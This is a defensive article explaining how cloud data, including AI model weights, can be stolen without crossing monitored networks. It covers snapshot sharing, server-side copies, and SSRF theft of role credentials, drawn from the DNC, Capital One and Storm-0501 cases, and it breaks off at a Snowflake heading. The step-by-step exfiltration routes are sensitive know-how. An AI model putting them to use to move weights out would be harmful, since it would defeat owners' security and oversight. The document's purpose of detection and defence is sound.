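# Cloud data theft that network egress monitoring does not see, and how to detect it for AI model weights

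## How data leaves a cloud account and what a network monitor can see

Companies that use a public cloud keep their data on machines belonging to a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and reach it over a network. At an AI company, that data may include model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model.

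Egress monitoring, a common defence against theft, watches the traffic that leaves a network the defender controls, by volume, destination or content. In the cloud it often misses thefts, even of large files that take time to move. A thief can take several terabytes out of a company's storage without showing up on its traffic graphs, because the data never crosses the network those graphs cover. *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in MITRE's public ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that a defender who watches for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers to another account at the same provider.

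### What a customer rents

A cloud tenancy is the set of accounts, storage and machines that one customer rents and controls inside a provider. AWS describes each account as a container for identities, resources and networks. For example, an AI lab's tenancy might hold a few hundred machines with AI chips, a virtual network that joins them, and a bucket, which is a named container for files in the provider's object storage. The lab keeps its finished model weights in the bucket. The bucket belongs to the lab, but it is not on the lab's virtual network. It is in a storage service that the provider runs for all its customers, with its own address.

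Each request for private data carries the credentials of an identity (a person, program or machine), and the provider checks them against written permissions. Those permissions can attach to the identity, the stored data, or both. AWS explains in *Why can't I copy an object between two S3 buckets?* that to copy a file between buckets in different accounts, a customer must set permissions on both the identity making the copy and the bucket (S3 is Amazon's object storage). If an engineer at the lab is allowed to read the weights, a thief with the engineer's credentials can read them too. Providers also issue role credentials, which are temporary keys, to machines and programs so that they can use cloud services. AWS warns that a developer with access to such a machine can take its keys and use them from the developer's own network.

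Cloud providers divide requests between a control plane, for managing resources, and a data plane, for reading, writing or copying stored data. In AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, creating a bucket is a control-plane request, while putting a file into the bucket or getting one out is a data-plane request. For the lab, changing who may read the weights is a control-plane request, and reading them is a data-plane request.

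According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, all management requests go to one web address, and each storage account has a separate address for its data, which keeps working when the management address is down. Microsoft also warns that controls on management may not apply to the data plane. For example, a lock that prevents users from deleting a database does not prevent them from deleting its contents with queries.

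The provider can record both kinds of request. A control-plane log lists management actions, and providers usually keep it by default. A data-event log lists individual reads, writes and copies of stored objects, and customers often have to switch it on and pay for it. The provider's services write both logs as they handle requests, wherever the requests come from, rather than by monitoring network traffic.

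Weights can sit on a machine's disks as well as in buckets. A customer can take a snapshot of a disk, which is a point-in-time copy that the provider keeps. If an engineer at the lab snapshots a server's disk before an upgrade, the snapshot includes any weights on that disk. AWS lets a customer share a snapshot with another account by editing the snapshot's permissions. The other account can then make its own disk from the snapshot. When AWS introduced the feature, it described the result as an identical copy of the disk. The original remains unaffected, so nothing goes missing.

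A recipient cannot use an encrypted snapshot unless the owner's account also shares the key, and AWS does not let customers share snapshots encrypted with its default key. Customers can share machine images and database snapshots with outside accounts in much the same way.

### Where the network sensors sit

A flow log lists network connections with their addresses and the number of bytes that passed. AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* says that its version captures traffic to and from network interfaces in the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), Amazon's term for a virtual network. A network interface is the software equivalent of the socket where a machine's cable plugs in. Traffic graphs usually show totals of such byte counts.

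Firewalls sit at the edge of a network and allow or block traffic, mostly by address. Proxies relay web requests for the machines behind them. A proxy can't read the content of an encrypted request unless the company sets it up to decrypt the request. However, AWS notes that a proxy can read the hostname without decrypting anything, and that the hostname of an AWS service normally includes its region. A monitor can therefore notice a machine contacting storage in a region where the company has none, but the hostname is much weaker evidence when the thief's bucket is in the same region as the victim's.

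All these instruments must be on the data's path, and the customer can install them only on its own network. Even there, AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists several kinds of traffic that flow logs omit, including exchanges between a machine and the provider's metadata service, which supplies the machine's role credentials. AWS may also skip some records because of capacity limits or internal errors. A customer's programs can also run on networks that AWS owns. AWS gives the examples of Lambda functions, which are small programs that run on demand, and SageMaker notebooks, which engineers use for machine learning. An engineer at the imaginary lab could open the weights in such a notebook, and the lab would have no network interface to monitor.

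The US government met an early version of this problem. In a December 2019 draft, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote that as agencies moved to the cloud, some of their traffic no longer passed through the national monitoring programme's sensors. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that those sensors sat at the agencies' internet access points. The draft proposed that agencies submit cloud flow logs as an equivalent. This was a sensible fix for cloud machines that exchange data with outside systems, but it does little for data that the storage service moves by itself, because flow logs also record traffic only from a customer's network interface onward.

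### Copies and reads that pass no sensor

In a server-side copy the provider moves the data between two storage locations, and the data never passes through the customer's machines. Providers offer this as a convenience. When Microsoft announced its current interfaces for the purpose, in *New Copy APIs for efficient data copy in Azure Blob Storage* (2019), it pointed out that the destination server reads straight from the source, so that a relatively small machine can direct the whole job. (A blob is Microsoft's term for a stored file.)

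The order of events appears in Microsoft's *Use AzCopy to copy blobs between Azure storage accounts with network restrictions*, a guide to the company's copying program:

1. The client, meaning the machine that asks for the copy, sends the destination store a request that names the source.
2. The destination store fetches the data from the source store in blocks, over private addresses inside Azure.
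3. The client sends a last request, which tells the destination to assemble the blocks into a file.

Only the requests and replies travel to and from the client. The source store checks whether the client has access, so permissions and storage firewall rules still apply, but the bulk of the data takes a route on which the customer has no equipment. Microsoft does not charge for bandwidth within a region, so the customer cannot spot the transfer from the bill either.

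Google Cloud's equivalent command, *gcloud storage cp*, defaults to a "copy in the cloud", which its manual page says neither uploads nor downloads the data. An optional "daisy chain" mode downloads each file to the user's machine and then uploads it to the destination. Both modes put the same file in the same place, but if the machine is on a monitored network, daisy-chain copying produces a large, visible transfer in each direction, while the default produces almost no traffic. AWS customers can also order copies in bulk, and *Copying objects using S3 Batch Operations* covers jobs whose destination is a different account.

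A thief can also skip the copy and read the files from outside. According to Microsoft, Azure storage accounts accept connections from any network by default, until the customer restricts them. The reader still needs permission, but valid credentials work from anywhere. AWS describes two ways this can go wrong. A developer may keep working from a coffee shop, outside the company's controls, with credentials that are still valid, or a thief may get hold of credentials that someone sent by email. In both cases the data goes directly from the provider's storage service to the reader, without passing through the company's virtual network.

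When one of the lab's own machines reads from the bucket, one end of the connection is on a network that the lab watches. AWS's *Gateway endpoints* explains that when a machine fetches a file from S3 by its public address, the traffic passes through the internet gateway of the customer's virtual network, although it never leaves Amazon's own network. A flow log on the machine's interface records the transfer, even though the bucket and the number of bytes may be exactly the same as in the coffee shop example.

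Google Cloud distinguishes three kinds of communication that a customer may want to control: from the internet to data in a managed service, from a virtual machine to a service, and between services. Only the second kind starts or ends on the customer's virtual network. Google sells a product that covers all three and presents it as a complement to network egress controls. The product is one way to build an access boundary, a set of organisation-wide rules that allow data access only from known identities, known networks and the organisation's own accounts. These rules act on requests to the provider, so they can stop a copy that no network sensor would record.

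### A two-terabyte model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Sending it over a completely full link would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s), or 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. If a thief sends the weights out through the lab's own network at 1 Gbit/s, the traffic graph shows a plateau for more than four hours, and a monitor with even a crude threshold could raise an alarm before the transfer finishes. At a lab that moves many terabytes every day, the plateau would be easier to miss, but it would still appear in the traffic data.

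If the thief instead orders a server-side copy of the same 2 TB, none of the model data crosses the lab's network link. Suppose that the provider moves the data in 100 MB blocks and that each block takes about 1 KB of instructions. The copy then takes 20,000 requests and about 20 MB of traffic, a hundred-thousandth of the model's size. That traffic crosses the lab's network only if the thief is working from one of the lab's machines, and not if they use stolen credentials on a computer elsewhere. Sharing a snapshot takes even less traffic, because the thief only has to change one permission and the recipient then makes the copy.

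### Three classes of theft

Thefts that escape egress monitoring fall into three classes, depending on where the data sits and who moves it.

In a transfer between accounts, the thief has the provider move the data from the victim's account to another account on the same cloud, by sharing a snapshot or making a server-side copy. The 2016 theft from the Democratic National Committee worked this way. The victim's network sensors record none of the data, and at most the small request that started the transfer. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists five log sources for detecting such transfers on Amazon's cloud. Four are the provider's records of management actions, such as a change to a snapshot's permissions. The fifth is flow logs, which the defender searches for high-volume internal transfers. Flow logs cover only traffic on the victim's network,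 so they can help only when a machine on that network carries the data, as in Google's daisy-chain mode.

A direct read needs only valid credentials and a connection to the storage service, as in the 2019 theft from the bank Capital One. If the thief reads from outside, the owner's network sensors record nothing. If the thief works through one of the owner's machines, the data has to pass through that machine, and ordinary egress monitoring has a fair chance of catching it. Direct reads can overlap with transfers between accounts. Microsoft's copying interfaces accept a source at any web address, so a thief could have Azure's servers fetch files from a different provider. For the owner of those files, this is a direct read, because the request comes from outside and the owner's provider treats it like any other download.

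The remaining class is theft from a third party that holds the data, typically a third-party data platform, which is a company that stores or processes customers' data in its own environment. Examples include Snowflake, whose customers lost data in 2024, and firms that host AI models for other companies. The thief may well use an ordinary direct read, but the network around the data belongs to somebody other than the data's owner, and the logs may too. AWS advises customers who restrict their buckets to known networks to make an exception for trusted partners who read from their own networks. The owner's bucket restrictions don't apply to the copies those partners make. If the imaginary lab hands its weights to a hosting firm and a thief takes them from there a year later, the lab's sensors will have recorded only the lab's own transfer to the host.

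## 2016 to 2018: snapshots and storage copied to another account on the same cloud

In 2016 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole data from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) in two ways. In the spring they sent data out over the DNC's own network, and in September they used its cloud provider to copy data into their own accounts. The September theft is the first well-documented case of a transfer between accounts on the same cloud. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) of twelve officers covers both thefts.

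### The Democratic National Committee

For the spring theft, the officers planted malware on the DNC's computers. On about 22 April they compressed gigabytes of files, and later moved them through an encrypted channel to a computer the GRU had leased in Illinois. Encryption hid the contents, but the files still crossed the DNC's network to an unfamiliar address, so the transfer would have been visible to an egress monitor. By about May the DNC knew it had intruders and had hired a security company, which began shutting them out in June.

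Network controls helped somewhat at that stage. In its lawsuit against Russia, the Democratic National Committee (2018) described a backup server on which the GRU placed malware in June. A few hours later, the DNC set a firewall rule that stopped the server from communicating with outside computers, and it believes the GRU got nothing from that machine. The DNC found the malware in October, after noticing the server trying to contact an address the GRU had registered.

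The September theft bypassed all this. According to the grand jury, the officers gained access to DNC machines at a cloud provider, explored them, and made snapshots using "the cloud provider's own technology". They then moved the snapshots to accounts they had registered with the same provider. The provider makes a snapshot from the disk, so the server doesn't have to send anything. A firewall rule like the one in June would therefore have made no difference.

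The machines held test versions of the DNC's analytics, the programs it used to study voter data. The DNC called them its most valuable and confidential tools and pointed out that opponents could run the stolen software.

The grand jury described the September theft in one paragraph, without saying how the officers got in, how much they took, or who noticed. In its complaint, the DNC named AWS as the provider and said that on 20 September a monitoring service run by CrowdStrike, its security company, discovered unauthorised users in the cloud servers. Forensic analysis then revealed the snapshots, which the DNC dated to between 5 and 22 September. If those dates are right, the thieves had been at work for 15 days before anyone noticed, and they took more data afterwards.

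Special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference, from the U.S. Department of Justice, gives a different date for when the GRU began making the snapshots: 20 September, the same day as CrowdStrike's discovery. If that date is right, the monitoring was fast and the theft still succeeded. The DNC was a plaintiff making allegations and cited no source for its dates, so it is hard to say how well the defenders did. Neither account explains what CrowdStrike's service detected. If it was odd behaviour on a server, the same service might miss a thief who only sends requests to the cloud provider.

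The Department put the loss at about 300 gigabytes, the size of a model with 150 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. It also reported that the thieves then moved the copies from their cloud account to computers the GRU controlled. At 1 Gbit/s, that transfer would take 40 minutes and would show up only on a traffic graph for the thieves' account, which the DNC could not monitor.

To reach the servers, DNC users had to log in to a private network with a password and then enter a six-digit code within 30 seconds. The DNC also limited which addresses could reach the servers, audited user accounts and monitored logins. These measures control access to the servers, but a snapshot request goes to the cloud provider's control plane. The DNC did not say how the thieves got permission to make a snapshot.

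### Sharing a snapshot

The grand jury wrote that the officers "moved" the snapshots. On AWS, the ordinary way to get a snapshot into another customer's account is to share it, which takes four steps:

1. An identity in the owner's account asks the provider for a snapshot of a disk.
2. An identity that may change the snapshot's permissions adds the 12-digit number of another account to the list of those allowed to use it.
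3. Someone in the other account makes a new disk from the snapshot, or copies the snapshot into that account.
4. The recipient attaches the new disk to a machine of their own and reads the files.

A thief needs the victim's permissions only for the first two steps. Once the recipient has made a copy, the victim can't get it back by removing the account number from the list.

AWS has a setting that blocks sharing snapshots publicly, that is, with every AWS customer. The setting still allows sharing with a named account, which is all a thief needs. AWS also keeps each snapshot within one region, so anyone who wants to share it in another region must first copy it there, but this takes only one extra request.

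Legitimate snapshot sharing looks almost the same as theft in the control-plane log. AWS has published a guide to automatically copying encrypted snapshots to other accounts on a schedule. At a company that does this, the log will contain many legitimate shares, and a thief's share will differ from them mainly in the receiving account's number.

### Buckets, replication and signed links

Customers can't take a disk snapshot of a bucket, but there are several other ways to copy weights from it to an outside account.

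Changing the bucket policy is the method closest to snapshot sharing. The policy is a document attached to the bucket that sets out who may do what with its contents. Someone in the victim's account who is allowed to edit the policy adds an outside account. An administrator of the outside account then grants this access to one of its identities, which copies the files into that account. As with snapshot sharing, the permission change is the only step taken from the victim's account.

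A thief who controls an identity that can read the bucket may not have to change the victim's permissions at all. The thief can create a bucket in an outside account, write a bucket policy that gives the victim's identity access, and use that identity to order a server-side copy. The identity must be allowed to read the source and write to the destination. If the imaginary AI lab lets its training machines write to any bucket, to avoid having to list the right ones, the copy will succeed without any permission change in the lab's account. This seems to me the most difficult case for a defender who watches for such changes.

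Someone with permission to edit a bucket's replication rules can have the provider copy each new file to a second bucket, which can belong to another account. The provider copies the files using a role that can read the source, and the second bucket's owner must grant that role access. On AWS, such a rule normally covers only files that arrive after it takes effect. A thief who set one up at the lab would miss the existing weights but receive every new checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The copies would keep arriving until somebody removed the rule, even if the lab had cancelled the stolen credentials.

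A signed link is a web address that carries its own permission. Someone with a storage key, or with credentials that can read the file, creates the link and sets when it expires. Until then, anyone with the link can fetch the file without an account. Microsoft's version is the shared access signature (SAS), which MITRE names as a way to share a victim's data with an outside cloud account. The holder of the link can put the data anywhere, such as on a laptop or in another storage account. A program with the storage key can create the link locally, so the provider may receive no request until someone uses it.

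### Encryption and the second permission

The DNC did not mention disk encryption among the protections it listed. Encryption would have mattered, because the thieves would have needed the key as well as the snapshots. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* sets out what the recipient needs, including permission to decrypt data and to re-encrypt it under a different key. (KMS is Amazon's key management service, and EBS is its disk storage.)

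The owner grants this in the key's policy, which is separate from the snapshot's list of accounts. An AWS tool that automates the sharing of encrypted snapshots has to change both. A defender can therefore give the two permissions to different people. If the lab's storage engineers can share snapshots but only two people in security can edit key policies, a thief with an engineer's credentials can share the snapshot, but the recipient can't open it. This separation does not stop a thief who controls an administrator with both permissions.

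In AWS's procedure for copying a snapshot between accounts, the recipient finishes by copying the snapshot under its own key. That copy doesn't depend on the owner's key, so withdrawing the owner's key after this step doesn't block access to the copy.

AWS doesn't allow snapshots encrypted with its default key to be shared, but a customer can copy the snapshot under a key they manage and share the copy. AWS documents this method for legitimate use and gives much the same instructions for database snapshots. A thief can do this too if the stolen identity has permission to copy snapshots and to create or use a suitable key. The default key prevents careless sharing, but to stop deliberate theft, a lab also has to limit who holds those permissions.

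Encryption helps least when the thief uses an identity that is already allowed to read the weights. The storage service decrypts the files for that identity, and the destination bucket can store the copy encrypted under the thief's key. Signed links have the same weakness, because the service treats anyone holding the link as permitted to read the file.

### MITRE's entry and the groups it lists

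MITRE created its entry on these transfers, T1537, in August 2019. Two months later, it released the first version of its catalogue to include techniques aimed at the cloud. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) reports that 36 techniques were added or updated for cloud platforms.

The entry defines the technique as moving data to another account that the thief controls on the same service. An earlier version, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, gave the purpose as avoiding ordinary downloads and "network-based exfiltration detection". MITRE has since removed that purpose and added file sharing, syncing and signed links. It has kept its warning about watching only for large transfers out of the cloud, and its point that transfers through the provider's own interfaces and internal addresses can blend into normal traffic.

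There is less evidence for the entry than its wording suggests. MITRE refers to "incidents" in which thieves backed up cloud machines and transferred the backups to separate accounts, but it cites only the 2018 indictment, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows. MITRE's October 2025 revision lists three groups as users of the technique, and the GRU is not among them. Two of them, INC Ransom and RedCurl, used tools for uploading files to Mega, a separate file-storage service. This fits the definition only loosely, and egress monitoring can catch an upload to Mega from a machine on the victim's network.

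The third group, Storm-0501, is a better example. Microsoft (2025) described this criminal extortion gang's attack on a large company with several subsidiaries. The gang already controlled part of the company's office network, where it found a program's account with the highest administrative role in the company's cloud directory and no second login factor. The gang reset the account's password on the office network, and the company's synchronisation service passed the new password on to the cloud. The gang then registered its own second factor, found a company machine from which the cloud would accept the login, and made itself owner of all the company's Azure subscriptions that it could reach.

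Some of the storage accounts were closed to outside networks, so the gang then changed their settings to allow access from the internet and from its own systems. It used its new role to get the storage access keys and copied the data out with AzCopy, Microsoft's copying program.

Microsoft wrote that the data went to the gang's "own infrastructure", but did not say whether that was in Azure. If it was, the gang transferred the data between accounts, as MITRE's listing implies; otherwise, it read the data directly from storage. Either way, the victim's network sensors would probably have recorded little of the data, because the gang had opened the storage to its own systems and did not need to route the files through the victim's machines.

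The gang deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backups, and removed some of the locks that blocked it. It then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams from an employee account it had taken over. Someone who steals model weights to run them has no reason to delete anything or contact the lab, so a lab could not count on discovering the theft this way.

Microsoft (2026) has since described a similar theft by a group it calls Storm-2949, which apparently tricked staff into approving password resets. Like Storm-0501, the group opened several Azure storage accounts to its own addresses and obtained their keys through the control plane. It then downloaded files from them straight to its own computer over multiple days, so this time the destination is clear and the theft counts as a direct read.

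## 2019: Capital One and the theft of a server's cloud credentials

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied credit card applications covering about 100 million people from the cloud storage of Capital One, a large US bank. She had obtained the role credentials of one of the bank's servers and used them from outside, so the theft was a direct read. Capital One did not notice the theft for almost four months, until someone alerted it by email. Court papers describe this theft in far more detail than the DNC theft, including what the bank's logs contained.

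### How a firewall gave up its credentials

*United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit ruling on an appeal of the sentence, describes how the thefts began. Thompson had worked on S3, and more than two years after leaving Amazon she started breaking into AWS customers' accounts. She scanned millions of public AWS addresses for servers with a particular mistake in their web application firewalls. A web application firewall screens the requests that visitors send to a website, so it has to accept connections from anyone on the internet.

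Capital One used an open-source firewall called ModSecurity. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that a configuration error let an outsider make the firewall relay requests to AWS's metadata service. Programs on a rented machine can get facts about the machine from this service, including its current role credentials, so engineers don't have to store permanent keys there. In 2019 the service answered any simple request that came from the machine, on the assumption that only the machine's own programs could send one.

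Server-side request forgery (SSRF) defeats that assumption. In general terms, it works like this:

1. An outsider sends a public-facing server a request that points to a second address.
2. The server, which relays or fetches web pages as part of its job, sends a request to that address on the outsider's behalf.
3. If the address belongs to the metadata service, the service treats the request as the machine's own and returns the role credentials.
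4. The server passes the reply back to the outsider, who can use the credentials from another computer until they expire.

An egress monitor would have had almost nothing to detect when the credentials were stolen. They are a short piece of text, so the exchange takes a few kilobytes at most. AWS's flow logs omit traffic between the machine and the metadata service, and the rest of the exchange looks like a visit to a website.

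The criminal complaint did not explain how Thompson got the credentials. TechTarget reported that SSRF was at first a theory held by outside experts, including Evan Johnson of the internet company Cloudflare. Amazon later wrote that it also believed SSRF was used.

### The route the data took

Thompson left a file describing the method on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the FBI's sworn account of the case, *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the file was dated 21 April 2019 and contained three commands and the names of more than 700 buckets or folders. The first command obtained credentials for a role with "WAF" (web application firewall) in its name. The second listed the bank's buckets, and the third copied data from those the role could read. Capital One tried the commands and found that they worked.

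The bank's logs also recorded where requests came from. Martini tied "a number of" the copy commands to an address belonging to IPredator, a company that relays its customers' traffic through servers in Sweden to hide their location. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) identifies the destination as a server at Thompson's home in Seattle. The files therefore went from Amazon's storage service across the internet to the relay, and from there to the house, without passing through the firewall or any other machine on the bank's virtual network. Data copied by any other commands may have taken another path, but the indictment mentions no other destination.

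Wiz (2019), a cloud security company, puts the stolen data at nearly 30 GB, the size of a model with 15 billion parameters at two bytes each. At 1 Gbit/s, the download would take four minutes. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 44 hours over a 100 Mbit/s home connection. Role credentials expire within hours, so a thief would have to return to the firewall several times for new ones. Each visit would give the defender another chance to notice the theft in the web server's records, though not on a traffic graph.

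The Ninth Circuit counted 98 million Americans in the stolen data. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, put the number at about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The applications contained names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories, but only about 120,000 US Social Security numbers. The bank had encrypted some of the most sensitive fields or replaced them with tokens, stand-in values that are useless by themselves.

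### A role that could read too much

Krebs on Security's source said that the firewall's role could list and read all the files in any bucket. The complaint states only that the role could list more than 700 buckets or folders, and that Thompson copied data from "certain" of them. A firewall does not need to read credit card applications. If Capital One had limited the role to what the firewall needed, Thompson would still have had valid credentials, but they would have given access to little data.

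Thompson's other targets give a rough idea of how much the role matters. The Ninth Circuit wrote that she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, downloading it if the credentials permitted. Stealing a server's credentials was therefore often not enough to get data. The numbers don't show how many organisations had kept their roles narrow, because she may not have tried every set of credentials.

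The permissions also explain why encryption protected so little. Edward Shamoon, the lead plaintiff in a shareholders' lawsuit, alleged that the bank's systems automatically decrypted data for anyone with Capital One credentials (Shamoon (2020), in *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*). The allegation fits how cloud storage commonly works, which is to decrypt a file for any identity allowed to read it. Tokenized data was better protected because reading a file does not turn tokens back into the original values. An AI lab can't replace weights with tokens, since a model needs its actual numbers to run. It could encrypt the files before storing them, with a key that only the machines running the model can use, so that a thief with a firewall's role would get unreadable files.

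Amazon blamed Capital One's settings. In a letter of 13 August 2019 to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief Stephen Schmidt wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He attributed the attack mainly to the firewall error, made worse by permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He believed an attacker who had got that far could have reached the data in several other ways.

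Critics blamed the design of the metadata service. Johnson told Krebs on Security that AWS could require extra identifying information in each request to the service, as Google already did, though he accepted that this could break customers' existing software. In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their view that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness. They pointed out that Google had added mandatory protection in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. According to CIO Dive, they also said that a researcher had warned AWS in August 2018. AWS called the senators' letter baseless.

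Amazon had the stronger case on why Capital One lost so much, because Thompson used the same method to collect credentials from other organisations, and most of them had no known data theft. Amazon's defence of the metadata service is less convincing. Schmidt wrote that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises among its customers, yet one person had gathered credentials from 200 of them. Mistakes in firewall settings were evidently common, and a single change by Amazon could protect customers who didn't know their settings were wrong.

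### What the logs held

Capital One already had most of the evidence it needed. Martini described these entries in the bank's logs:

- On 12 March, someone at an IPredator address tried to reach the bank's data.
- On 22 March, someone used the firewall's role to list the bank's buckets several times. The requests came from exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The bank said the role did not list buckets in its ordinary work.
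- The same day, someone used the role to copy files. The role read one of those files at no other time between 1 January and 20 July.
- On 21 April, someone listed the buckets again from another IPredator address.

A rule that flagged any bucket listing by the firewall's role could have raised an alarm on 22 March, without anyone judging whether 30 GB was an unusual amount of traffic for a bank. The entry about the single file shows that Capital One had a data-event log for at least some of its storage.

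The *Consent Order* (2020) from the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly explains why nobody acted. It found that Capital One had moved to the cloud without effective risk assessment and lacked adequate controls against data loss. It also faulted the bank's "dispositioning of alerts", meaning how it decided what to do about each one. The bank's auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some that the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

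The OCC did not say whether any alert had concerned Thompson. *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection with Bank Data Breach*, on the legal news site Mondaq, notes that the regulator did not explicitly refer to the 2019 theft. However, the order requires the bank's auditors to apply lessons from "the cybersecurity breach root cause analysis", which very likely refers to that theft.

Shamoon's other explanation was that so many employees and programs had legitimate access to the bank's data that an improper request would be difficult to spot. He also alleged, partly on the word of former employees, that about a third of the security division left in 2018 and that the division had failed to install security software the bank had bought. The volume of legitimate requests might well hide a thief who used an analyst's account. It explains less in this case, because a firewall's role has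 a narrow purpose and listing buckets was unusual for it.

Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, 117 days after the copying on 22 March, when someone outside the bank emailed its address for reporting security problems with a link to the GitHub file. According to the Ninth Circuit's account, the sender was Kat Valentine, a security professional to whom Thompson had sent private messages in June with links to the data and threats to distribute it. The bank's staff now knew what to look for, and they confirmed the intrusion two days later, on 19 July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*.

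An attacker can also delete logs. Thompson used stolen credentials to start servers in some customers' accounts, mined cryptocurrency on them, and deleted the evidence of the mining from the victims' logs. The entries about Capital One's buckets survived, so investigators could match the listing of 21 April to the time on the GitHub file.

### Penalties and the trial

In August 2020, the OCC ordered Capital One to pay $80 million. A separate consent order with the same findings required the bank to improve its network perimeter controls and its ability to detect sensitive information leaving its systems. Stronger perimeter controls might have blocked Thompson's first request to the firewall, but they would not have stopped the downloads, which went directly from Amazon's storage service to her. Capital One also settled customer lawsuits for $190 million, according to *Former Seattle tech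 worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud, five counts of unauthorised access to a protected computer and one count of damaging a protected computer. It acquitted her of identity theft and of a charge concerning access devices. The range under federal sentencing guidelines was 14 to 17½ years in prison, but Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation. He also ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution.

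Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence as unreasonably light, by two votes to one, but left the convictions in place. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that Lasnik then imposed nearly the same sentence again and conceded that he had explained the first one poorly. Thompson received time served, five years of supervised release, including three years of home confinement, and 250 hours of community service.

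### Session-based metadata access

In November 2019 AWS released a second version of its metadata service, which requires a program to open a session before it can ask for credentials. The program sends a special type of request, receives a token, and includes that token in every later request. In an SSRF attack, the attacker can usually make the server send only a simple request to an address the attacker chooses. That request can't obtain or include a token, so the attacker gets no credentials. Wiz judged that the new version would have stopped Thompson at this step. A more serious flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the machine would still expose the credentials, because those programs can open a session.

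AWS left the old version running alongside the new one so that customers' existing software would keep working. A critic on dotat.at called the technical merits of the change "underwhelming" and noted that customers had to update their software by hand to benefit. The critic suggested letting programs read credentials from a file on the machine instead, because a relayed web request normally can't reach such a file. AWS gave customers a way to count how often their machines still used the old version, so they could find the software that depended on it before switching it off.

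Many customers left the old version on. *Cloud Metadata Abuse Threat Actors* (Zaveri and Schondorfer, 2023), which drew on hundreds of incident investigations and security assessments, reported that the old version was still commonly enabled by default. AWS has since made newly introduced machine types accept only the new version by default, but older servers keep their old setting until somebody changes it. At an AI lab, forgotten servers matter most, because a test machine with the old metadata service and a role that can read the weights puts the lab in the same position as Capital One.

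### Alerts when credentials leave their machine

The logs can also show when role credentials are used away from the machine they were issued to. The provider knows which machine that is, and each logged request includes the address it came from. If the credentials belong to a machine in the bank's account and the request comes from a relay in Sweden, something is probably wrong.

GuardDuty, AWS's paid monitoring service, makes this comparison. It can alert a customer when someone uses a machine's credentials from an address outside AWS or, since January 2022, from a machine in another customer's AWS account. After the Capital One theft, Amazon named GuardDuty as one of the services that could have helped. Netflix had built its own system for detecting stolen AWS credentials by 2018. William Bengston, the engineer who described that system publicly, had joined Capital One as director of cloud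 security about two months before news of the theft broke, according to Krebs on Security.

Such an alert works well for detecting the theft of weights because it does not depend on the volume of data or on any sensor in the lab's network. However, it arrives only after someone has started using the credentials, and a thief can download 30 GB in minutes. A two-terabyte download leaves more time to respond, but only if someone on duty can cancel the role's access. Some companies route their cloud traffic through their own offices, which produces the same pattern for innocent reasons, and staff who see such alerts every day may stop reading them. The comparison also covers only credentials issued to machines, because an engineer's credentials have no fixed machine to compare with.

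An intruder who uses the compromised machine itself to copy the files does not trigger the alert, because the credentials never leave that machine. Ordinary egress monitoring may catch that transfer, so a lab has reason to keep both the alert and egress monitoring.

An access boundary could have stopped the theft. If Capital One's buckets had accepted the firewall's credentials only from the bank's own network, Thompson could still have obtained the credentials but not used them from home.

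### The MLflow flaw of 2026

In August 2026 attackers exploited the same kind of weakness (CVE-2026-64849) in MLflow, an open-source tool that engineers use to record training runs and store and manage the resulting models.

This case is harder than Capital One's. The bank could have removed its firewall's access to credit card applications without losing anything, but an MLflow server often stores model files in a bucket and serves them to engineers on request, so its role must be able to read them. A lab can restrict that role to the models the server manages, but those may be the files a thief wants. The lab therefore depends more on session-based metadata access, on keeping the server off the public internet, and on rules that reject the server's credentials when they are used from anywhere else.

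## 2024: Snowflake customers and data held on a third-party platform

In April 2024 criminals began logging in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, an American firm whose customers store and analyse large amounts of data on its service. Snowflake runs the service on the big cloud providers' machines. The criminals used the customers' own passwords, copied the data, and tried to sell it or extort money from its owners. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, calls the group UNC5537 and published a report about it on 10 June 2024.

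By then Mandiant had warned roughly 165 organisations that thieves might have reached their data, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). Cybersecurity Dive quotes Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's technology chief, as saying that the group had entered the accounts of over 100 customers. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the group had tried to extort money from five to ten.

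### Passwords stolen years earlier

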